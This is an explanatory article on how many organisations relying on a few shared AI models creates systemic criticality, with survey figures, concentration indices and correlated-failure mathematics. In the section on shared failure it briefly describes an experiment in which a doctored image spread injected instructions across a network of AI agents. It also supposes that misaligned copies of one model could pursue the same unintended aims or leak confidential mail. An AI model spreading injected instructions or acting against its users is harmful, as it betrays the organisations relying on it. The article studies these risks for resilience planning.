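# Shared dependence on a few AI models as a source of criticality

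## What does it mean for a model to be critical without being given authority?

Many organisations now do part of their work with large AI models that they did not build, and a good number of them use the same few. AI safety researchers, financial regulators and engineers have all asked what follows from this. One answer is that a model can become critical to society without anyone putting it in charge of anything. Each organisation relies on it only a little, but its failure, withdrawal or misbehaviour would affect them all at once.

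Suppose a thousand organisations each use the same model for one small job. A law firm uses it to sort incoming email, a software company to check code before release, and an insurer to draft decisions on claims, which an employee reads and signs. Any one of them could hand the job back to a person next week by paying some overtime, and an auditor who visited only one would probably find little to worry about. But if the model stops working or starts making the same mistake everywhere at once, a thousand organisations need spare staff on the same day, and the customers of many insurers wait for their money.

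### The terms

Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues at Stanford introduced the term *foundation model* in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) for a large AI model that is trained once on broad data and that many organisations can adapt to different tasks. They chose the word "foundation" because such a model is incomplete and others build on it. The company that trains the model and offers access to it is the *provider*, and an organisation that uses it in its own work or products is a *deployer*. The EU's AI Act defines both terms slightly differently. According to a table of definitions published by the Bundesnetzagentur, a German federal regulator, a provider can also be a body that has someone else develop the model and markets it under its own name, and a deployer is a body that uses an AI system "under its authority". The legal definition therefore puts each deployer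 in charge of its own use, but neither definition covers all the uses combined.

The *weights* are the learned numbers that make up a model. Copies with the same weights share the same strengths and defects, wherever they run. The thousand organisations all use one set of weights, each with its own instructions, data and checks around it, though they may think of themselves as having a thousand assistants.

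A system is *critical* if its failure, loss or misuse would cause harm too large to contain or reverse in time. Recovery time matters, so a payroll system that breaks and catches up the following week is a nuisance, while a power grid that fails in January is critical. The definition depends only on consequences, so a system can be critical even if nobody approved it for an important role.

A *monoculture* is a population of users or systems that all depend on the same component. The word comes from farming, where a field planted with a single crop species is more likely to be lost entirely. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, use a narrower definition, in which a single algorithm makes all the decisions in some domain, and they warn against concluding that this is bad from a quick comparison with crops. They weigh objections about people whom every decision-maker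 rejects, people's ability to understand and game the system, and the loss of varied information. Their doubts about these objections are fair, but they are much less relevant to what happens when the shared component breaks.

The last borrowed term is *common-mode failure*, the failure of several supposedly separate systems from one shared cause. Electropedia's *common mode failure* (2014), an entry in an online engineering dictionary, uses similar wording from the International Atomic Energy Agency. But the International Electrotechnical Commission reserves "common cause" for failures that come from a single cause, and uses "common mode" to mean only that several items fail in the same way, possibly for different reasons. The distinction matters for AI. When a provider's service goes down, a thousand deployers stop for one reason. When two models from different companies misread the same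 sentence, they fail in the same way but may or may not share a cause.

Analysts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission count a common-cause event only if the components fail close enough together to put the plant's task in doubt, and only if a "coupling mechanism" connects them to the cause. Both conditions also apply well to the thousand organisations. The cause might be a defect in the weights, and the coupling mechanism is the model they share. Timing matters just as much, because temporary staff could probably cope if the same defect surfaced at three organisations a month.

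### How a model becomes critical

A single organisation can make a model critical in several ways. It can give the model formal authority, as when a hospital's rules let the model's output decide which patient a doctor sees first. Its staff can come to rely on the model out of habit, approving whatever it suggests even though they officially make the final decision. It can also give a model with a trivial task the passwords to payment systems, medical records or machinery.

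*Aggregate criticality* can arise without any of these reaching a dangerous level anywhere, because it comes from the combined reliance of many deployers, none of which makes the model critical alone. In *The AI Resilience Gap*, a paper on how British financial firms should prepare for AI failures, Shelby (2026) describes a similar case within one firm. A single provider supports the firm's customer-service assistant, several internal productivity tools and a system that reads documents when new customers sign up. "No individual use may be critical", Shelby writes, but losing the provider would affect all of them at once. The example is imperfect, since the same paper elsewhere rates a customer-service assistant as highly critical on its own, but the reasoning still holds. Shelby recommends that the firm assess the provider as an exposure in its own right.

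Criticality is harder to assess for a whole society than for one firm. A firm can list its own tools, but as Shelby points out, no single firm can see how many others rely on the same supplier, and only a body with a view of the whole sector could find out. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes this situation as a network in which a few points matter a great deal because many others connect to them. An AI system in such a network may work as intended wherever anyone tests it and still contribute to serious harm across the network.

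### The argument in four premises

The case for aggregate criticality has four parts:

1. Many deployers rely on one model.
2. Their failures share a cause.
3. Harm grows faster than the number of deployers that fail.
4. Nobody can replace the model in time.

If all four hold, the model is critical, although no deployer made it so. They rest on different kinds of evidence, and some are much better supported than others.

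The economics of foundation models encourage many deployers to share one model. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, point out that training a model costs a great deal while serving one more customer costs very little, so the average cost falls as use grows. They conclude that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, though they expect intense competition among models behind the frontier. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) similarly argues that developers can only justify the expense of a foundation model if people use it repeatedly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a small number of models already underpin applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields. Market shares and surveys of firms give some evidence of how widely deployers share models, but it is incomplete because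 outsiders often cannot trace who uses which model. Connor Toups, lead author of a study of commercial AI systems, says in Stanford HAI's article *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) that his team did not know where those systems were in use or who the downstream users were.

There is little dispute that every adapted version of a foundation model inherits the defects of the original, as Bommasani and colleagues observe. It is less clear how similar the resulting failures are. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (Blier-Wong, 2026) notes that insurers using the same model still differ in the risks they cover, in their fine-tuning (extra training on their own data) and in the calculations they run on the model's output. The same error can therefore cause a large loss for one insurer and almost none for another.

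The premise may also hold for deployers who use different models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which people independently wrote programs to one specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than if their failures had been independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus later repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents and again found substantial common-mode failure. Outages show the effects of a single shared cause, and comparisons of errors across different companies' models show how far the problem extends beyond one provider.

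**Harm can grow faster than the number of failures.** Invented numbers illustrate this premise. Suppose each of the thousand organisations needs five temporary workers to take its job back, and the agencies have 1,000 workers available. If 50 organisations fail together, they need 250 workers and get them. If 200 fail, they need all 1,000. If all thousand fail, they need 5,000, and 800 organisations go without. Between the last two cases, the number of failures rises fivefold, while the number of organisations without help rises from zero to 800. The same applies to any help that deployers draw from a common pool, such as staff, emergency credit or a rival provider's computing capacity.

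Sharing a model matters because it makes the worst case far more likely. The size of the increase depends on the correlation of failures, meaning how much more often two deployers fail together than they would if their failures were independent. Evidence for this premise comes from financial crises and simulations, and there is little of it for AI specifically. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) placed agents built on language models in simulated financial markets and found that their correlated behaviour could create risk that tests of single agents miss. The paper's theory predicts that this risk persists as the population grows, but its experiments did not test the effect of population size. Without the premise, a critic can fairly reply that aggregate criticality is only the sum of ordinary dependence.

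**No replacement in time.** The organisations in the opening example seem able to take their jobs back, but Shelby's classification shows how that might change. A dependency is *substitutable* if the firm could adopt another model or provider with acceptable effort, *degradable* if it could fall back on a reduced service such as a manual process, and *irreducible* if it has no workable fallback. Shelby argues that a manual fallback only counts if the firm still employs people who can do the work and who practise it. A degradable dependency can therefore become irreducible without anyone deciding that it should, as those people leave or lose the skill.

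The usual remedy is *multi-sourcing*, or arranging to use models from more than one provider. Blier-Wong warns that a second vendor may run the same underlying model, in which case switching would not remove the defect. A safer standby for an insurer is a plain statistical model that uses only its own structured records. A fallback that works for one deployer may also fail when many switch to it at once, because they draw on a common pool of capacity. The most direct test of whether deployers can switch is the record of real outages and withdrawals, especially how quickly deployers recovered and what they fell back on.

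### Three kinds of shared failure

"Failure" has covered several different events so far, and the argument runs differently for each of them.

A shared model can become *unavailable* if the provider's service goes down or the provider withdraws the model. Everyone notices within minutes. In Blier-Wong's example, a group of insurers uses one proprietary model to interpret claim documents. If it disappears, they may be unable to process claims, and payments at several insurers may fall behind at the same time. Services that look unrelated may also depend on the same cloud provider.

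A model can also be *wrong* while it keeps running, which Shelby regards as the characteristic way AI fails. A language model might mistake a threat of legal action for a lawsuit already filed, in the files of every insurer that uses it. Or a firm might gradually take on a new type of customer while a model scores its credit applications. The scores arrive on time and in the right format, and monitoring shows no problem, but the decisions get steadily worse. The time taken to replace the model is counted only from when somebody notices. A provider can cause such a decline unintentionally, by changing how much computation the model spends on an answer while keeping the same version name. Even a correction can cause trouble. Blier-Wong describes an update that raises the estimated flood risk in one region and leads several insurers to cut back cover there at once. Each may be acting sensibly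 on better information, but householders could still find it much harder to get insurance.

Finally, a shared model can *act against its users*, either because an attacker manipulates it or because it is *misaligned*, meaning that it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. *Multi-Agent Risks* cites a laboratory experiment by Gu and colleagues on networks of up to a million AI agents, programs in which a model takes actions as well as answering questions. One doctored image started instructions spreading from agent to agent until they had compromised the whole network, and the number of steps grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the model is misaligned, copies with the same weights would plausibly have the same unintended aims. Their actions at a thousand organisations could then all push in one direction, whereas the harms from ordinary errors would be unconnected.

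The same deployer may rely on a model heavily in one of these senses and hardly at all in another. The law firm that uses it to sort email loses very little in an outage, since the lawyers can read their own inboxes for a day. Wrong sorting is worse, because a court deadline may sit unread in the junk folder. A model that acted against the firm could do grave harm, because it reads every confidential letter and could pass them on if it can also send mail. For the insurer, an outage is the more serious problem, because it holds up payments to people who need them. An employee reads each draft decision and will catch some of the errors. Since the model can only write drafts, a misaligned one could do little beyond slanting the wording in ways the employee might miss.

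The number of organisations that use a model is therefore a weak measure of how critical it is. Outage records are also limited, since they show which organisations cannot work without the model but not which have given it access to their mailboxes.

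## How concentrated is reliance on a few models?

It is hard to check how many deployers rely on the same model, because most customers see only the company they bought from. Suppose an insurer buys software that drafts replies to claims. The vendor wrote the screens, the instructions to the model and the link to the insurer's files. When a claim arrives, the software sends the text to a model through an API, a channel by which one program calls another. The model provider's servers answer using a particular set of weights, which may change while the product name stays the same. The provider often rents those servers from a cloud company, and they run on specialised chips from another supplier.

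Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025), a report on a debate in Washington, uses a similar division into chips, cloud computing, model development and applications. Model weights should be a separate layer, because a provider may offer one model through several clouds, and anyone with enough hardware can run a copy of a model if its weights are public.

Now suppose that the insurer's personnel department buys a tool for screening job applications from a second vendor, and its programmers buy a coding assistant from a third. All three products may call the same model. The insurer would then have three suppliers but depend on one model, possibly without anyone there having chosen this or knowing it. In *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), firms ranked "hidden" models embedded in other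 products among the three risks they expected to grow most. Third parties supplied 65% of the AI uses in human resources and 64% of those in risk and compliance, compared with a third of AI uses overall.

Who is affected by a failure depends on the layer where it occurs. A bug in a vendor's claims software affects only that vendor's customers, while a defect in a model's weights affects every product built on them, whichever cloud it runs on. An outage in a cloud region may disable competing models as well as software unrelated to AI.

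A firm that avoids a cloud provider can still rely on it through its vendors, and the chance of this rises quickly with the number of vendors. In a survey for Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 46% of financial firms used Amazon's cloud, as did 55% of the vendors that sell to the industry. If a firm avoids Amazon but buys from three vendors, each with an independent 55% chance of using it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.45³, or about 91%. This is only a rough estimate, because real vendors' choices are not independent and a vendor may use Amazon for something other than the product the firm buys.

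Even the insurer's single line from application to chip is a simplification. The Artificial Intelligence Consortium, a group of public and private experts convened by the Bank of England, discussed this in June 2026. According to the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), participants in a consortium workshop recognised that most uses involve several connected models and components, each of which may change separately. The February minutes record members' complaints that vendors make changes at short notice and that firms can see little of a model's design or update schedule.

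### What British financial firms report

The best regular count comes from the Bank of England and the FCA, which have surveyed the industry four times. They published the latest results, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2026), on 26 October. *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, summarises them, and *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) adds some comparisons with earlier years. "Materiality" is each firm's own rating of how much a use matters, based on factors such as the number of customers it affects and its possible effect on the firm's solvency.

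| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms responding | 118 | 196 |
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| Third-party share of all AI systems | 33% | 39% |
| Third-party share of high-materiality systems | 35% | 53% |
| AI systems rated high-materiality | 16% | about 7% |
| Top three cloud providers' share | 73% | 79% |
| Top three model providers' share | 44% | 54% |

The two columns are not strictly comparable. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions both changed, and that most of the detailed findings come from the 105 firms that completed the full survey. The results cannot be taken to represent the whole sector.

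Still, firms now buy in a disproportionate share of the AI they consider important, and the change is large enough to take seriously. In 2024, a bought-in system was about as likely as one built in-house to rank as high-materiality. In 2026, if 7% of all systems are high-materiality and third parties supply 53% of those, then roughly 9.5% of bought-in systems are high-materiality, against 5.4% of the rest. This result depends heavily on a few large firms, though. According to Lewis Silkin, the top ten respondents account for 62% of all high-materiality systems, so a decision by one big bank could move the 53% by several points. Firms also count differently, and one member noted at the June meeting of the Bank's consortium that firms do not agree on what a "use case" is.

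The top three providers' shares measure concentration better than third-party use does, since a third party may be a small company that sells a fraud detector. For 2024 the Bank asked each firm to list the three main providers it used for cloud, models and data. The top three model providers made up 18% of all the names given in 2022 and 44% in 2024. The 2026 figure of 54% covers only providers of model APIs, a narrower category. The 2024 survey still included many older statistical methods. Gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees and is common in credit scoring, made up 32% of uses, and foundation models 17%. By 2026 generative AI, which produces text, images or code, made up 56% of reported systems. Some of the rise in concentration may therefore reflect a change in what firms buy. Even so, a bank that replaces a specialist's scoring tool with a general model from a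 large provider has moved to a more widely shared component.

A figure like 54% is the top three providers' share of relationships, and it doesn't directly measure how many firms depend on them. Suppose every firm names exactly three model providers. The share would be 54% if 54% of firms named all of the top three and the rest named none, but it could also be 54% if every firm used at least one of them. A fault at the top three would stop work at about half the sector in the first case and affect all of it in the second.

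Lewis Silkin reports that 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built, compared with 24% for third-party systems. For highly material third-party systems, according to Legal 500, 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and contractual terms. The survey probably understates how much firms share models, because a firm that relies on its vendor's assurances may not know which model the vendor uses, in which case it could not report the model to the Bank.

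Firms still give these systems little authority. Lewis Silkin reports that 80% of respondents already use AI agents, but mostly to recommend actions that people then decide on, and only 2% use agents with broad autonomy. Even counting planned uses, fewer than 10% expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or start payments. This combination of modest uses at each firm and a few suppliers behind them is close to the situation that worries people about aggregate criticality. The materiality ratings would not reveal it, because a firm rates the effect on itself, and "low" means that it could cope if the rest of the market were working normally.

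### The Herfindahl index

Economists have a standard way of turning a list of market shares into one number. The *Herfindahl index* is the sum of the squared shares. If supplier *i* has share *s<sub>i</sub>*, as a fraction of one, then

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + s<sub>n</sub>²

A single supplier gives H = 1, and four equal ones give 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. The inverse, 1/H, is the *effective number of suppliers*, meaning the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same index. If one of four suppliers has 97% of the market and the others have 1% each, the effective number is only about 1.06, which reflects how little the three small ones matter. H is also the probability that two supply relationships picked at random are with the same supplier.

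In the Cambridge survey, for example, 76% of financial firms used OpenAI's models, 57% Google's, 35% Anthropic's and 15% those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. These figures add up to 183% because firms could name more than one provider, so the first step in measuring concentration is to divide each by 183.

| Provider | Firms using it | Share of the total | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 76% | 41.5% | 0.172 |
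| Google | 57% | 31.1% | 0.097 |
| Anthropic | 35% | 19.1% | 0.037 |
| DeepSeek | 15% | 8.2% | 0.007 |
| Total | 183% | 100% | 0.313 |

The concentration index is about 0.31, and the effective number of suppliers is about 3.2. These figures somewhat overstate concentration because they leave out other providers that firms use. Adding four more providers, each used by a hypothetical 10% of firms, would raise the effective number to about 4.6.

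The British figures give only a range for the effective number of providers. The top three model providers have 54% of relationships between them, so the effective number could be as high as 10.3, if the three are equal and everyone else is tiny, or as low as 3.4, if one company has nearly all of the 54%. For cloud, where the top three have 79%, the range is 1.6 to 4.8. The Bank could narrow both ranges by publishing each provider's share without naming anyone.

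The index also depends on whether one counts by provider, model weights or cloud. Two OpenAI customers may use different models, so counting by weights would spread the shares more thinly than counting by provider. Counting by cloud would probably concentrate them again, because rival models can run in the same company's data centres. In Cambridge's survey, the top three cloud providers serve more than 80% of the financial firms surveyed. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US communications regulator, told the Washington debate that three companies control two-thirds of American cloud capacity. He was arguing for regulation, and Broadband Breakfast's headline summary reports the figure as two-thirds of "AI compute", which is a different and less certain claim.

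### Several models and a changing leader

The Cambridge numbers are also evidence against the gloomier view of concentration, because they imply that many firms use more than one provider. If 76% of firms use OpenAI and 57% use Google, at least 33% must use both.

How reassuring this is depends on how they use the accounts. A bank that can send the same customer letter to either of two models has a backup. If it instead uses one model for letters and the other for code, it has no backup for either job, and a failure at either supplier would stop some of its work. The bank would give the same survey answers in either case.

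The lead among the most capable models has also passed back and forth between a few companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. So far, this is some evidence against Vipra and Korinek's argument that the market for these models tends towards natural monopoly, because the lead would not keep changing if one company were pulling away for good.

Frequent changes in which model is best need not make reliance less concentrated. Deployers do not change supplier every time a better model comes out, because they have instructions tuned to the old model, tests they have already run, and a contract. The same three or four companies may also be taking turns in the lead. If deployers did switch to the leading model each time, they would all adopt it within weeks of one another, when its defects are least well known. That would be more dangerous than a slow market in which half of them stay on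 last year's version.

In August 2026, as InfoCom's *Moody’s* (2026) reports, the credit-rating agency Moody's warned that most financial firms rely on a fairly small set of model and cloud providers, and that an outage at a large one could spread quickly across customers and industries. It also thought that large banks and insurers have some protection, because they keep their own data and have years of practice in negotiating technology contracts, and that open models and partnerships can limit part of the dependence on particular suppliers. Open models do help with prices and withdrawal, since no supplier can switch off a copy that a bank runs on its own machines, but they help less with defects. Two banks that download the same open model share its weights, just as two customers of one API do, and so do two vendors that adapt the same base model and sell the results under different names.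 Surveys of supply relationships may miss this overlap, because these banks and vendors may have no such relationship with the original developer.

Some who publish on this subject have a stake in the answer. techUK, a trade body for technology companies, published a report around the time of the survey arguing that British finance can be "sovereign" without owning its technology if it has control and choice. Wraight sets that argument beside the 53% figure, and the two do not conflict. Law firms such as Lewis Silkin sell advice on the contracts they urge clients to strengthen. Market-share tables from investors in a provider need even more caution, because those investors gain if the provider looks popular.

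### Why market share does not measure dependence

Suppose that 950 of the thousand organisations use provider A to sort email. The other 50 are insurers that use provider B to process claims, and they have since let go the staff who used to do it. If A went down for a week, people would have to sort their own email, but a week without B would stop claims at 50 insurers, and rehiring would take months. Anyone looking at market share would worry about A instead, because it has 95% of the relationships and the effective number of suppliers is 1.1.

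Dependence on a model includes both what its users lose when it stops working or goes wrong and how long they need to recover. Spending and the volume of text processed are poor measures of dependence because they only show how much people use a model while it works. Spending also reflects price as well as need, and a marketing department can generate more text in a day than a claims desk does in a year without depending on the model more.

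Measuring this concentration would take a record of each important use at each firm. The record would need to give the exact version of the model, the vendor and cloud that supply it, and its permissions, such as whether it can send what it drafts. It would also need to give how long the firm could carry on without the model, what fallback the firm has, and when it last tried that fallback. It should list the fallback's own model, vendor and cloud too, in case the second vendor runs the same model. A regulator could then add up the records by model weights, provider and cloud, and see how many firms would need the same replacement on the same day.

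The Bank and the FCA already ask firms which suppliers are critical to them and hard to replace. Lewis Silkin reports that firms described many of their cloud relationships as both, but only a minority had tested a plan for leaving. These findings are better evidence of dependence than the 79% figure. The Treasury has designated four suppliers as critical third parties, all of them cloud businesses, so official attention is also most advanced in cloud services.

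Work on measuring reliance on models is at an earlier stage. *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that the FCA told firms in October 2026 to understand their supplier concentration, including any reliance on a single model. Members of the Bank's consortium are working with an industry task force to make the AI supply chain more transparent, from hardware up to foundation models. But a firm can report only what its vendors disclose. Lewis Silkin lists model updates and transparency about a model's limitations among the points that firms now negotiate in AI contracts. A clause requiring the vendor to name the underlying model and give notice before changing it would probably improve the count more than another survey question.

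## How does shared dependence change the worst case?

A complete record of that kind would show how many organisations are exposed to one model, but not how often they fail together. Two groups of deployers can have the same average number of failures, yet one can have far more failures on its worst days.

### How much the number of failures varies

Suppose each of N deployers fails during a fixed period, such as a day, with probability p, and the failures of any two have correlation r. If r is 0, one deployer's failure doesn't change the probability that another fails, and if r is 1, they all fail together or not at all.

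Let X<sub>i</sub> be 1 if deployer i fails and 0 if it doesn't. The mean of X<sub>i</sub> is p, and its variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is p(1 − p). The number of failures, S, is the sum of all the X's, so its mean is Np whatever the value of r. The variance of a sum is the sum of the separate variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. There are N variances of p(1 − p), and N(N − 1) ordered pairs whose covariance is r × p(1 − p). Adding them up gives

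Var(S) = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

Suppose there are 1,000 deployers and p is 0.01. The mean is 10 failures per period for every r. The standard deviation is about 3 if r is 0, about 32 if r is 0.1, and 99.5 if r is 1. When r is 1, all the deployers fail together in one period out of 100 on average and none fail in the others, so no period has the mean number of failures.

Small correlations matter because there are many pairs. An r of 0.001 would be hard to notice between two firms, but among a thousand it doubles the variance. A large group also cannot rely on its members' failures offsetting one another. The appendix to *Sums of Possibly Associated Bernoulli Variables* (2014) uses the same sum to show that r cannot be lower than −1/(N − 1), because a variance cannot be negative. For 1,000 deployers, that limit is about −0.001.

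The variance of the *fraction* of deployers that fails is p(1 − p)[r + (1 − r)/N], which falls only to a floor of p(1 − p)r as the number of deployers N grows. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* derives the same floor for trading agents, and in its simulated markets the floor was about half the variance of a single model.

### The beta-factor model

The standard deviation doesn't describe what a bad period looks like. Reliability engineers often use a simple model for that, which Lagos and Ávila (2026), in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*, trace to Fleming and describe as still the default in standards such as the IEC's 61508. It splits each unit's failure probability Q into two parts:

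Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ

The first part covers failures that a unit has on its own. The second covers failures from a shared cause that disables every unit at once. The *beta factor*, β, is the second part's share of the total.

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, each deployer has a probability of about 0.009 of failing on its own in each period and 0.001 of failing from the shared cause. On average, all 1,000 fail together once in 1,000 periods. In the other periods, about nine fail, and rarely more than 20.

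The corresponding r follows from the chance that two given deployers fail in the same period, which *Model Risk in Credit Risk* (2019) gives as rp(1 − p) + p². In the beta-factor model, the two fail together from the shared cause with probability 0.001, or separately by coincidence with probability of about 0.009², or 0.00008, for a total of 0.00108. Subtracting p² (0.0001) and dividing by p(1 − p) (0.0099) gives an r of about 0.099. For rare failures, then, β and r are almost equal, and a deployer population with r = 0.1 could be one that collapses completely once in a thousand periods.

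The worst case could also be much milder. Suppose instead that a fault appears in one period out of eleven and hits each deployer with probability 0.11, and nothing else goes wrong. Each deployer still fails with probability 0.01, and r is still about 0.1. But when the fault appears, about 110 deployers fail, and the chance that all deployers fail in the same period is practically zero. Two populations can match in average, correlation and standard deviation and still have worst cases that differ by a factor of nine.

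Several other papers show that the dependence between pairs doesn't determine how severe joint failures can be. Lagos and Ávila compared failure models for networks of up to 30 components, setting every model to the same pairwise dependence. When that dependence was 50%, the average number of components that failed together at the first failure ranged from 1.9 to 15, depending on the model. The beta-factor model gave the lowest figure because most of its failures involve a single component, but its rare shared failure disables all 30. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) considers a majority vote among many samples from a language model, each wrong 5.5% of the time, with a correlation of 0.12. If one common shock explains all of the correlation, the vote still fails 0.7% of the time however many samples it uses. Other patterns with the same correlation allow a failure rate of up to 3.1%. Fitted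 models can also underestimate joint failure in real data. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), 67 models attempted 330 problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of them (5.2%). That is about twice the share that a formula fitted to the pairwise figures predicted, though 17 problems is a small sample.

The beta-factor model is crude. According to an NRC handbook, nuclear plant operators have mostly replaced it with models in which a cause can disable only some of the units, but it may still be useful when information on shared failures is scarce. Such information is certainly scarce for AI deployers. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) applies the model to three AI agents that vote on an answer. It defines β as a share of the strongest agent's failure probability, because a cause that defeats all three agents can't occur more often than the strongest one fails.

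### When correlation makes things worse

Shared dependence matters to an insurer that covers all thousand organisations, even though the average number of failures is the same. The insurer expects ten claims per period in every case, and can cover that average with premiums. With r at 0 it needs enough money for perhaps 25 claims in a very bad period, but under the beta-factor model it needs enough for a thousand. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) cites remarks to the Financial Times by Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who said that insurers may be able to absorb a large loss at one customer but cannot easily price correlated losses from the failure of an AI provider.

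For society as a whole, the effect of shared dependence depends on how harm grows with the number of simultaneous failures. A shared model may also be more reliable than the systems it replaces, and Blier-Wong points out that one fix to a common model can benefit every insurer that uses it. For example, a shared model might fail with probability 0.002, causing all 1,000 deployers to fail at once, while independent systems might each fail with probability 0.01.

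If harm is proportional to the number of failures, the shared model is better. It causes 1,000 × 0.002 = 2 failures per period on average, against 10 for the independent systems. A lot of ordinary harm is roughly proportional, because having to work an afternoon's overtime or apologize to a customer harms a firm about as much whether or not other firms have the same trouble that day.

Now suppose that other firms' spare capacity can cover the first 100 failures, so only the failures beyond 100 cause harm. The shared model produces 900 harmful failures with probability 0.002, an average of 1.8 per period. The independent systems produce almost none, because the chance that more than 100 of them fail in the same period is less than 1 in 10<sup>60</sup>.

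| | Each deployer's failure probability | Expected failures | Expected failures beyond 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 0.002 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Independent systems | 0.01 | 10 | almost 0 |
| Separate systems with β = 0.2 | 0.01 | 10 | 1.8 |

This result does not require a sharp threshold. The independent systems cause about ten failures in every period, and the shared model causes a thousand in one period out of 500. The shared model is worse if a thousand simultaneous failures do more than 500 times as much harm as ten. If harm were proportional to the number of failures, they would do only 100 times as much. Harm has to grow much faster than the number of failures in this example because the shared model is five times as reliable. If it were only as reliable as the independent systems, sharing would be worse whenever harm grew any faster than the number of failures.

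The last row of the table weakens the case for replacing a shared model with several separate ones. If a fifth of the separate systems' failures come from a cause they all share, such as similar training data or the same cloud region, they produce the same 1.8 harmful failures as the single model and eight additional ordinary ones. The benefit of separate systems depends on their failing independently, and models from different companies tend to make some of the same mistakes.

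Regulators can use *expected shortfall*, the average outcome in the worst few per cent of cases. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary paper by two Federal Reserve researchers, proves that when AI agents share a common shock, the expected shortfall of the average harm per agent has a floor that doesn't fall as the number of agents grows. If the thousand organisations fail independently, an average of about 1.9% of them fail in the worst 1% of periods. With a million independent organisations, the figure falls to about 1.03%, barely above the ordinary 1%. With β = 0.1, it stays near 11% for any large number of organisations. The theorem is sound given its assumptions, but it assumes the common shock and doesn't show that real organisations share one.

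### What sets the threshold

In the earlier example, where each organisation needed five of the 1,000 available temporary workers, the threshold was 200 failures. In general, the threshold is roughly the help available in time divided by the help each failed deployer needs.

Nagaraj and Lee subtract the controls that can limit an agent's harm from the harm it could do, counting only controls that can act in time, before the harm is complete. They also allow for the possible harm to rise and the controls to work less well under stress. This could easily happen to the thousand organisations. A staffing agency may use the same model to match workers to jobs, and would then be slowest to send people on the day when everyone asks for them. The threshold might be 200 on a normal day and 80 on that day.

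Like spare staff, a rival provider's unused capacity raises the threshold, but only for deployers that can switch to it in time. A firm whose engineers have already tested their instructions on a second model might switch in an hour, while a firm that hasn't done this would first have to rewrite and test them.

Duration can matter as much as the number of failures. If an insurer can pay a claim three days late without hurting anyone, a one-day outage does little harm even if it stops every insurer. The "period" in these calculations should therefore be about as long as a deployer takes to recover. If recovery takes a month, two firms that fail three weeks apart need the same help at the same time and should count as failing together.

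The threshold can also fall without any change in the model or in who uses it. If each organisation employs fewer people who can do the work by hand, and so needs ten temporary workers instead of five, the threshold halves from 200 to 100. Raising it again costs money. A reserve big enough for 500 failures would cut the shared model's expected harmful failures from 1.8 to 1, but in the example the organisations would use it only once in 500 periods. A firm that pays for its own share also gets little credit for making everyone else safer.

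Some harms have no threshold. If a model leaks a confidential letter at each of a thousand law firms, spare staff can't bring the letters back, and Nagaraj and Lee accordingly give no credit for later containment when an action is irreversible. But such harms may simply add up, with each leaked letter doing about the same damage to one client. In that case, a rare shared failure that leaks a thousand letters is no worse on average than a thousand separate leaks. Irreversibility makes a failure more serious, but it doesn't determine whether simultaneous failures do extra damage. They would if, for example, the letters together let someone blackmail half the judges in a country.

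### Why a withdrawal and an error differ

Correlation depends on the kind of failure. If a provider withdraws a model, nearly every deployer that uses it through the provider loses it, so the shared part is close to 1. The NRC's handbook treats the loss of a support system at a nuclear plant in much the same way, with everything that relies on the system unavailable until it recovers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which sets out how insurers might cover AI agents, warns that retiring a widely used model could change the risks of many businesses at once.

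Not all users of a shared model lose it at once. A deployer that runs its own copy of an open model can keep using it after the provider withdraws it, and a provider that gives a year's notice lets its customers leave at different times. An unannounced outage is probably the clearest case of a shared failure.

A wrong answer reaches fewer deployers, because most errors need a particular kind of input. Suppose a model misreads one type of clause that appears in one document out of 10,000. A deployer that processes 100 documents a day has about a 1% chance of encountering the clause each day. One that processes 50,000 a day will almost certainly encounter it, probably several times. The model has the same defect in both cases, but how often it causes trouble depends on what each deployer sends to the model. A failure model in which a shared fault hits each unit with some probability suits these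 errors better than the beta factor does.

*The Insurability Frontier* gives an example of each kind. In one, a model starts inventing facts for a certain class of prompts, and in the other, a regulator removes a model from the market. The paper says that each would affect every insurer's customers "simultaneously". That is right for the removal but overstated for the errors, which would reach only the customers that send such prompts, and at different times.

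When somebody finds a defect that has caused scattered small mistakes for six months, every deployer may stop using the model and recheck its old files in the same week. They would then all need staff at once, as they would after a withdrawal. If nobody finds the defect, the deployers never compete for help, but the mistakes keep accumulating.

### No measurement across real deployers

There appears to be no published measurement of how strongly failures correlate across real deployers of a shared model, so the values of 0.1 and 0.2 used here are only illustrations. Blier-Wong proposes a suitable experiment, which would compare the prediction errors of insurers that use a common model before and after each one fine-tunes it on its own claims. Nagaraj and Lee also describe their parameters as illustrative, and call fitting them to deployment data the central open problem.

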